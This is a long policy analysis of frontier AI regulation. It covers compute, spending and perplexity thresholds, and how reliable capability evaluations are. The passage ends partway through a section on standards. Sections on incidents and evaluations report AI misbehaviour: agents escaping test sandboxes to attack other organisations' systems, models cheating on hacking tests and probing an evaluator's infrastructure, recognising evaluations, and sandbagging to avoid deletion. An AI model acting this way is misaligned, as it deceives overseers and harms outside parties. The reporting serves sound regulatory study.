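Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* says its counts of operations don't adjust for how precise the numbers are, and SB 53 doesn't either. Many chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer that switches to lower precision can reach a threshold sooner without the model learning proportionately more.

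Training compute is only loosely linked to capability, but when developers use similar methods, larger training runs generally produce better models. Large runs are also expensive, so a high compute threshold exempts universities and most small companies.

### The figures in the law

| Amount of compute | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Suggests that a model is general-purpose |
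| One-third of the original training | EU guidelines | Whoever modifies the model this much becomes a provider |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 | SB 53, the proposed FRONTIER Act and South Korea's decree | Makes a model a "frontier model" in the US texts; one of several conditions in South Korea |

The first two rows come from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. The 10^23 figure applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text, and it is only an indication. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

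Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold using criteria in Annex XIII such as size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users.

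### A model with 70 billion weights

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The 6.3 × 10^24 operations used so far are well above the level the EU treats as a sign of generality and below the level at which it presumes systemic risk. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the model better at programming. The model writes millions of programs, software checks them, and the training rewards the model for those that work. If this takes another 4 × 10^24 operations, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

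The later training counts because the Act's recitals include the computation used for everything meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. But the total is only 3% over the threshold, so a small error in counting the computation used for millions of attempted programs, many of which failed, could put the model on the wrong side of it.

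If a different company did the reinforcement learning, the one-third rule would apply. A third of the original training is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, and the reinforcement learning used nearly twice that, so the company would become the provider of the modified model. Its documentation would have to cover only its own changes.

Most modifications are far smaller. A company that fine-tuned the original model with 10^22 operations would use 0.16% of the original compute and stay well outside the rule. The fine-tuning could still accidentally weaken the model's safety training. The rule protects small companies from paperwork, but it is a poor guide to which modifications are dangerous. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has published a study on judging modified models by changes in their behaviour rather than by compute.

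### The same ability for less computation

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If an ability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

C₀ / 6^t

| Years later | Operations needed for what once took 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
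| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, the training compute needed for the model would be below even the 10^23 FLOP that the EU treats as a sign of generality. The estimate is uncertain and the pace may change, but gains of only threefold a year would still cut the compute needed to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years.

The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10^26, or 94 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass that threshold in the coming months.

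Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses efficient new models and catches models that are no longer among the most advanced. The provider of a fairly ordinary model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations has a good argument for rebutting the presumption, but the AI Office has to spend time considering it.

It is harder to say whether a model should escape the heavier duties once newer ones have surpassed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition keeps up with progress without amendment, and it suits the paper's purpose of deciding which companies need specialised auditors. It is less suitable as a test of danger, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen keeps that ability when a better model appears, although defenders may have had time to prepare.

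Pistillo and Villalobos, cited by Ansari, identify four other ways to stay below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more computation each time the model answers. The last needs no extra training. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. Ansari still thinks compute is useful for a first screening, which seems right because very large training runs deserve attention.

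### Most new Claude models are below 10^26

The US threshold already misses some leading models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to a post by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, which the technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as LessWrong user backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

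The California law, SB 53, may still cover Anthropic. According to the National Law Review, it applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, even one model above 10^26 operations. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and another LessWrong user guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above the line. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework.

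Other duties apply only to frontier models. California requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, so a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would not need one, however capable it was. Anthropic could publish a report anyway, but the public would be relying on its goodwill. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, because a developer's safety framework would have to cover only its frontier models.

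A company that used equally efficient methods and never trained anything larger would be outside both texts, however much it spent. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026 at just under $10 billion, about what the FRONTIER Act's highest tier requires over three years. But the bill's spending tiers apply only to companies that have already met the compute test, so a company could spend just as much on a series of training runs of 9 × 10^25 operations each and have no obligations under it.

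Kaplan's disclosure also shows that compute is hard for outsiders to check. A developer can easily count its own compute, but others often have to rely on the figure it gives. McCandlish said that people had often overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models. About half of the notable models in the database that Our World in Data uses have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest leading models.

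### Who can change the threshold

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives says the thresholds should account for efficiency gains, cover models that present catastrophic risk, and leave out those that do not. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but only Congress could do that.

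There is some justification for letting the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, because this prevents an official from extending federal duties to thousands of small developers without a vote. But the bill requires a review only every two years, and if training efficiency improved sixfold each year, it would be 36 times as high by the end of that period. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold within a fixed range, for example to no less than 10^25, and keep the revenue and spending tests to protect small companies.

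In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The department invited comments until June 2026 (*Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). In November, the Governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These could make being a covered developer more expensive, so the definitions may soon matter more.

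The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, without a new Act. It has been slow to do so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February 2026 that prioritised a review of the threshold but "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but according to Bertuzzi it had not committed to doing so. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

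Postponing the criteria is a mistake if the Commission then only raises the compute threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would free many overtaken models from the heavier duties, but it would also miss more of the efficient models, which the Commission would have to find and designate individually. The Commission can draw on six external studies that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025, including one on compute thresholds, one on identifying high-impact capabilities and one on using a model's reach as a criterion.

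### Money, test scores and official judgment

Some bills set their thresholds by spending instead of compute. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Accountants can check these figures, and the bill would cover a company like Anthropic whether or not its models reached the 10^26 compute threshold. But a spending test can miss a small company that cheaply trains a capable model on a stronger model's outputs.

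Revenue is an even rougher guide. SB 53 uses it only as a second test, so a developer with a very large model but under $500 million in yearly revenue has lighter duties. This eases the burden on start-ups, but investors can fund a company with almost no revenue to build a dangerous model. A revenue test also misses government laboratories because they don't sell anything.

A benchmark index comes closer to measuring capability itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses one that combines many tests into a single score. A law could cover every model above a certain score, no matter how the developer trained it. But the score has a margin of error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a likely range from about 151.5 to 158.4, so a threshold of 155 would leave it unclear whether the law should cover the model. A single score can also miss a model that is excellent at virology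 but mediocre at everything else. Capability tests already have ordinary errors, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would also have a reason to make its model do badly on them.

The Commission can cover such specialized models by officially designating them. Under Annex XIII, it can consider factors such as a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A model also counts as having wide reach in the EU once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. But officials first have to notice the model, and a developer cannot plan for a decision that depends on the officials' judgment.

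| Test | Known before training? | Who is wrongly caught | Who is wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Developers of large models that others have overtaken | Developers with very efficient methods |
| Revenue | Yes | A rich company with a modest model | A well-funded start-up or a government laboratory |
| Spending | Mostly | A company that spends heavily on harmless models | A small company that copies a strong model cheaply |
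| Benchmark index | No | A good all-rounder with no dangerous skill | A dangerous specialist, or a model that hides its ability |
| Designation | Rarely | A popular model whose risks officials overestimate | A new model that officials have not noticed |
| Perplexity | Roughly | A strong text predictor with limited skills | A model that owes its skills to reinforcement learning |

### A limit on perplexity

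The last row of the table refers to a proposal from OpenAI. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by how well they predict text after pre-training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea of common limits.

Suppose a model reads T tokens that were not in its training data, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

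loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because a more efficient training method lowers it. Developers can also forecast it fairly well before a large training run.

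Kaplan welcomed the proposal in December but raised three objections. The first is that perplexity does not register what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The technology site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report the scores that four OpenAI models received on Anthropic's internal capability index:

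| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored 12 points higher. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes the same pattern in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These scores come from Anthropic's own index, and Anthropic tested the models in different configurations, so small gaps mean little. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to explain by differences in configuration.

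Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily adjust the training to make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Comparisons are difficult even when everyone is honest, because the result depends on the test data and on how each company divides text into tokens, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026).

Suppose one model divides a page into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 per token, while another divides it into 200 and has a loss of 2.4 per token. The second model predicts the page better, because its total loss is 480 against 500 for the first, even though its loss per token is higher. Regulators could solve this problem by measuring loss per character on a shared set of secret texts, but that would not stop a developer from deliberately making its model score worse.

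The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. While the limit held, companies could also find better training methods, as Lorica notes, and then advance quickly once it rose.

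The first objection rules out a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed using perplexity with other measurements. The second is more serious for a law than for an agreement among companies that let outside evaluators watch their training. Even then, the evaluators would need to know what an honest result looks like, and recent figures are unusual. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital. The rise in capability scores has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. Until they know, a legal limit on loss might take effect years earlier or later than lawmakers intended.

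Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related measures of how much research AI does itself and how well people oversee AI agents. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry the company, but only people with access to its internal records could verify them.

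### When the danger comes before the release

Covering the right models is of limited use if the duties start too late. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a model. Most of the AI Act's duties for models start when a provider places a model on the EU market.

In the incidents of summer 2026, AI agents acted on other organisations' computer systems earlier than that, while developers and evaluators were still testing the agents. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure, according to a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) expects such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

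A report published on release day could not have prevented these attacks. Warnings to downstream companies would not have helped the organisations attacked, because they were not customers. The danger came from testing, which most laws on frontier models treat as a precaution. A law that requires more tests of hacking ability without requiring secure places to run them could make such incidents more likely.

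Companies may also keep a model internal for months. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. Employees and their AI agents may therefore be working with a model much more capable than any on the market before most legal duties apply to it.

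The EU and US texts treat this period differently.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 | The company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above 10^26 | Same as California |
| Testing before release | Research and testing are exempt, though providers must assess risks from development | A large developer's framework applies; some serious incidents must be reported | Any loss of control over a frontier model must be reported |
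| Internal use | Exempt if it is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments | The framework must cover the decision to use a model internally |
| Release | All duties apply | Transparency report due | Transparency report due |

The AI Act's exemption for internal use doesn't cover every unreleased model that a company uses itself. A model that answers customers' emails is probably essential to a service, which would put it outside the exemption. Lawyers could argue either way about a model that writes the code for the company's next product. The exemption for testing is the one relevant to the summer's incidents, and it is the main legal obstacle to any EU penalty for them.

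The US texts address internal use more directly. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model will evade oversight while they are using it internally. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally, much as they would before a release.

However, both US texts have a gap during training. They define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 and tests an early version of the model after 8 × 10^25. If that version breaks into another company's network, the developer is already a frontier developer, because it has started a large enough run. But the model has not yet passed the threshold, so the developer could argue that it has no frontier model to report on. A court might reject that argument, and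 lawmakers could prevent it by covering any model that the developer intends to train beyond the threshold. The EU's notification rule already takes planned training into account.

The case against early duties is that most versions of a model never leave the laboratory and do no harm. Developers make thousands of them, and an official review of each would halt research. Early results can also reveal trade secrets. These are good reasons not to require approval for every experiment, but much weaker reasons not to require developers to keep agents under test away from the open internet, protect the weights and report an escape within days.

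Such duties don't require a precise measure of each model. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise even if a company never offers a model to outsiders, and they recommend auditing the company as a whole. A law could also work at the company level, applying containment, security and incident-reporting duties to every company that spends more than a set amount on developing general-purpose models, say $1 billion over three years, regardless of how much compute any one model used. This would impose some needless precautions on companies whose models turned out to be harmless, and the law would still need compute or capability tests to cover small companies with dangerous models. But a large developer would know its duties before training began, and it could not avoid them by keeping a training run just under 10^26 operations.

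## Whether capabilities can be measured well enough for law

Any law that depends on a model's capabilities needs tests that detect those capabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform on tests before release and what they do in real use. They report that safety testing before release became less reliable during 2025, because models more often distinguished tests from ordinary use and exploited loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore release a model without discovering a dangerous ability.

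A capability evaluation has five steps. Evaluators name a harm, choose tasks to represent it, try to get the model's best performance on those tasks (elicitation), score the results, and estimate from the scores how much the model adds to the real risk. They can go wrong at every step, and their errors can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Governments and AI companies fear that a model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Nobody can safely test this directly, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used five safer laboratory tasks that together resemble the work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt the tasks. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to have access to the leading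 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The models' uplift is the difference between two such groups. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial was too small to show that the models were no help. Hong and colleagues assumed when planning it that about 19% would succeed without models and 40% with them. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Even if they had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

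Other measures were more favourable to the models. The group with access to the models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers' best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, though the uncertainty range included no improvement.

The choice of tasks also limits what a regulator can learn from the trial. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would have to. Computer-based tests have different gaps. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) points out that existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. A model could therefore do well on these benchmarks and still give poor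 advice about an ambiguous picture.

### Better on a screen than at the bench

In another experiment, the models helped a great deal. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest problem. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four tests that also had expert scores, beginners with models beat experts who had only the internet.

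*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that considers both experiments, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their participants and tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

Part of the explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. One task began with choosing the right materials from a list, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so poor manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the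 wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method, and the success rate among those 29 was 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time its results came out in February 2026. A mid-2025 finding of no significant uplift is therefore weak evidence about a model on sale in December 2026, and any regulator that relies on slow trials will have this problem.

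In the largest of the recent experiments, Amazon tested one of its own models before release. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. The researchers decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if the difference in grades was statistically significant at the 5% level and at least a tenth of the grading scale. Both conditions had to hold for people who planned from scratch and for people who improved an earlier plan.

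The model passed that mark in only one of the four areas, the radiological one. Yet experts rated its instructions as expert-level in all four, in 19% to 69% of cases. An evaluator who had graded only the quality of the answers would have flagged all four areas instead of one. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model did not pass the mark in any area when it was retested.

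This is a good design for law because nobody could move the threshold after seeing the results. But no one carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of whether they would work are guesses, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

### Getting the model's best performance

Experiments with people also measure how good those people are at using chatbots. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to them. In the computer-based study, the models often did better alone than when beginners used them, scoring 49% alone and 25% with beginners on one molecular biology test. A more practised user might do much better with the same model, so these studies may understate what it makes possible.

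When a model works by itself as an agent, elicitation depends heavily on how long evaluators let it run, which they usually limit with a token budget. The UK's AI Security Institute found that about 8% of its hacking tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

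The AI Security Institute also compared 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, and found that the longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent needs to complete it. The Decoder reports that a task that takes a person a week may need billions of tokens. A test with a fixed token limit therefore stops agents before they can finish the longest tasks, which are probably the ones that matter most for a serious attack.

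Some evidence suggests that the problem has limits. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours strict controls on AI, reports that extra computation brings diminishing gains and that scores level off past a certain number of tokens. If so, evaluators could raise the token budget until the score stopped rising. This rule is reasonable but expensive, and the newer models that the AI Security Institute tested were still improving at its higher budgets.

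### Counting what the model really did

In a hacking test, evaluators hide a secret string of characters in a computer system and pass any model that produces it, but a model can find the string without breaking into the system. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models on 23 tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task as intended only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes, they searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the testing equipment.

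The raw score was therefore about 59% too high. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. One by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of records. Telling the models not to cheat and threatening them with failure cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to catch cheating in its own tests and treats the count as a minimum. In one test that its staff had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing equipment. A model that does this has failed the task but has shown some of the ability the task was meant to measure, so scoring it zero would also be misleading.

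Tests also become too easy. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that models had outpaced the hacking benchmarks just before an August deadline for new US testing standards. A model that solves every task gets the same score whether it is slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

Harder and more realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and a few of them used it against real systems. The institute then paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened, as described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes were necessary, but an agent without open internet access may do worse than an attacker's agent would. Evaluators can partly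 make up for this by copying useful websites and tools into a closed network.

### Models that recognise tests

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release model considered that it might be under evaluation. A model that acts on this possibility could behave well in the test and badly afterwards, although a model can consider it without acting on it.

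Evaluators cannot rely on a model's output to show that it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

How much it matters that a model recognizes a test depends on what the evaluators want to know. If they are testing whether the model will usually refuse to help a criminal, recognition can spoil the result directly. If they are testing whether it is able to help, recognition matters only when the model deliberately does worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes a case in which a model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. One case does not show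 that sandbagging is common, but it does mean that a low score no longer proves a lack of ability, even when the evaluators chose good tasks and gave the model plenty of time.

Evaluators can train a model further on tasks similar to those being tested, which may bring out an ability it has been withholding. This requires deeper access than ordinary customers have, so a law that relies on capability tests should give official evaluators that access.

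### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose an evaluator tries 300 times to make a model give dangerous help, and the model refuses every time. Let p be the true chance of failure on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The largest p still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

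p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model never fails in 300 trials, it might still fail nearly 1% of the time. As a rule of thumb, that upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. The true rate might be zero, but 300 trials cannot show that. If people make a million such requests, the model could fail up to about 10,000 times.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still consistent | Failures this allows in a million uses |
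|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Automated testing makes 30,000 trials affordable for short questions, but not for agents that each use 50 million tokens. The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the trials are independent and resemble real use, and trials seldom meet either condition.

Evaluators often write a few questions and reword them. If the 300 trials were 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model always treated the ten wordings alike, the evaluator would in effect have only 30 trials, and the limit would rise from 1% to 9.5%. All the trials also use the same model with the same safeguards, so one new trick for getting past them could make many of the refusals fail together.

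Trials also do not resemble what attackers do. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a skilled attacker. Even a random sample of 300 requests from real use would have a 74% chance of including none from skilled attackers. Attackers also keep trying. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 different attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the method.

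Law can put more weight on a test that finds a dangerous ability than on one that doesn't. One verified break-in proves that a model can break into the tested computer system under the test conditions, but three hundred failed attempts don't prove that it can't, because the next evaluator may have better tools or more patience.

### Forecasting the next model

Lawmakers want to know what models will be able to do by the time a rule takes effect. The smoothest trend they can use as a guide is in the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, it reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above both the previous high of 169 and the earlier trend.

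At 14 points a year, a five-point rise should take a little over four months. The forecast was not far off, given the index's margin of error. A government could reasonably extend the trend line to estimate roughly how strong the best models will be in six months, provided it allows for a faster rise.

The index is much less help with a particular danger. The AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same results. A forecaster could not have predicted from a series of zero scores when the first success would come, let alone that the next model tested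 would succeed every time.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds the same difficulty in a larger set of tasks. It is hard to predict from older models which tasks new ones will become able to do. But 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell one generation of models from the next. A full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens a run, or as many as 27 billion tokens for one model. A developer could use a small test like this during training to learn that a model is stronger than the last one, and then look for the new abilities before giving anyone access.

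Experts can also overestimate what people can do with models. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with models and 12% of those without would finish the central tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. So a forecast of a dangerous ability may justify preparing for it, but the forecast is poor evidence that a model already has that ability.

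### Is this too weak for binding limits?

The case against binding limits is that a developer could lose a product worth billions because of a test result that would have been different with another token budget or a stricter check for cheating, and that a limit might stop a harmless model and let a dangerous one through. This is a convincing argument against treating a passed test as proof that a model is safe. It is also convincing against any law that needs an exact probability of catastrophe, as the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks does, because none of the studies above comes close to supplying one.

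Defenders of limits reply that other industries regulate despite large measurement errors. Toxicologists often take the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals and divide it by 100 to set a safe daily intake for people. Engineers design aircraft structures to bear 1.5 times the greatest load they expect.

A margin can work for AI where evaluators know roughly how large the measurement error is. Suppose lawmakers want extra precautions for any model that could solve 60% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. Testing with a small token budget might understate a model's score by 8 percentage points, based on the AI Security Institute's figure, and chance variation with 100 tasks could lower it by about another 8. The precautions should then start at a measured score of 44%. Some models that score between 44% and 60% will actually be below the threshold, so their developers will have taken unnecessary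 precautions. This is easier to accept if the precaution is tighter security than if it is a ban.

The comparison with other industries is weaker than it sounds, though. A larger dose of a poison is generally more harmful, and a steel beam doesn't behave differently under test. AI evaluators don't know how much to allow for a task missing from their tests or an ability withheld during them, and a model's successor may exceed the margin in one step, as happened with Zero Energy.

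Aviation is a closer comparison. Regulators want the most catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of thumb above, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead test the parts, calculate how they could fail together and install backups. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 hours and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. AI developers also use several safeguards, but they cannot simply multiply the failure rates, because one clever attack may defeat two safeguards at once.

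Whether current tests are good enough for law depends on the rule. They can support a law that requires stronger security and restricted access when evaluators find a dangerous ability or cannot rule one out after a serious attempt. But they are not good enough to justify freeing a developer from all precautions because its model showed no dangerous ability in a test.

Any result should also be temporary. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. They describe four levels of confidence that an audit could provide. Auditors cannot yet reach the top two, and they could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

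### Results that would settle the question

A larger laboratory trial with current models would help. If about 6.6% of beginners succeed without a model, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than three times the size of the 2025 trial. The new trial should include some people who already use models well, and the researchers should announce beforehand what difference would count as dangerous. If a trial that size found no meaningful uplift even for skilled users, the case for strict limits based on biological risk would be much weaker, at least until the next generation of models.

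Evaluators could keep a public record of their predictions. Before each release, they would list abilities they believe nobody will get out of the model within six months, and afterwards they would count their mistakes. If 59 predictions in a row were correct, on sufficiently different abilities, that would show with 95% confidence that the evaluators are wrong less than 5% of the time. Such a record would justify lifting some restrictions after a good test result. If the predictions often failed, lawmakers would have to base more of the duties on things they can check directly, such as security and spending.

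It is hardest to know whether evaluators can find an ability that a model withholds. To test this, one team could train models to hide particular skills, mix them with ordinary models and give the whole set to independent evaluators who don't know which are which. If the evaluators found nearly every hidden skill, a low score would again be decent evidence that a model lacks the ability. If they missed many, adding more tasks to the same tests would not help.

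## Writing and checking technical standards

A test result has no legal effect until someone writes down what the developer must do about it. Lawmakers can write that requirement loosely or precisely, and can leave the details to officials, a standards committee or the developers.

### One requirement in three forms

Suppose a legislature wants to stop general-purpose models from helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. It could choose any of these wordings:

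- A principle: "Developers must keep the risk that their models assist cyberattacks acceptably low."
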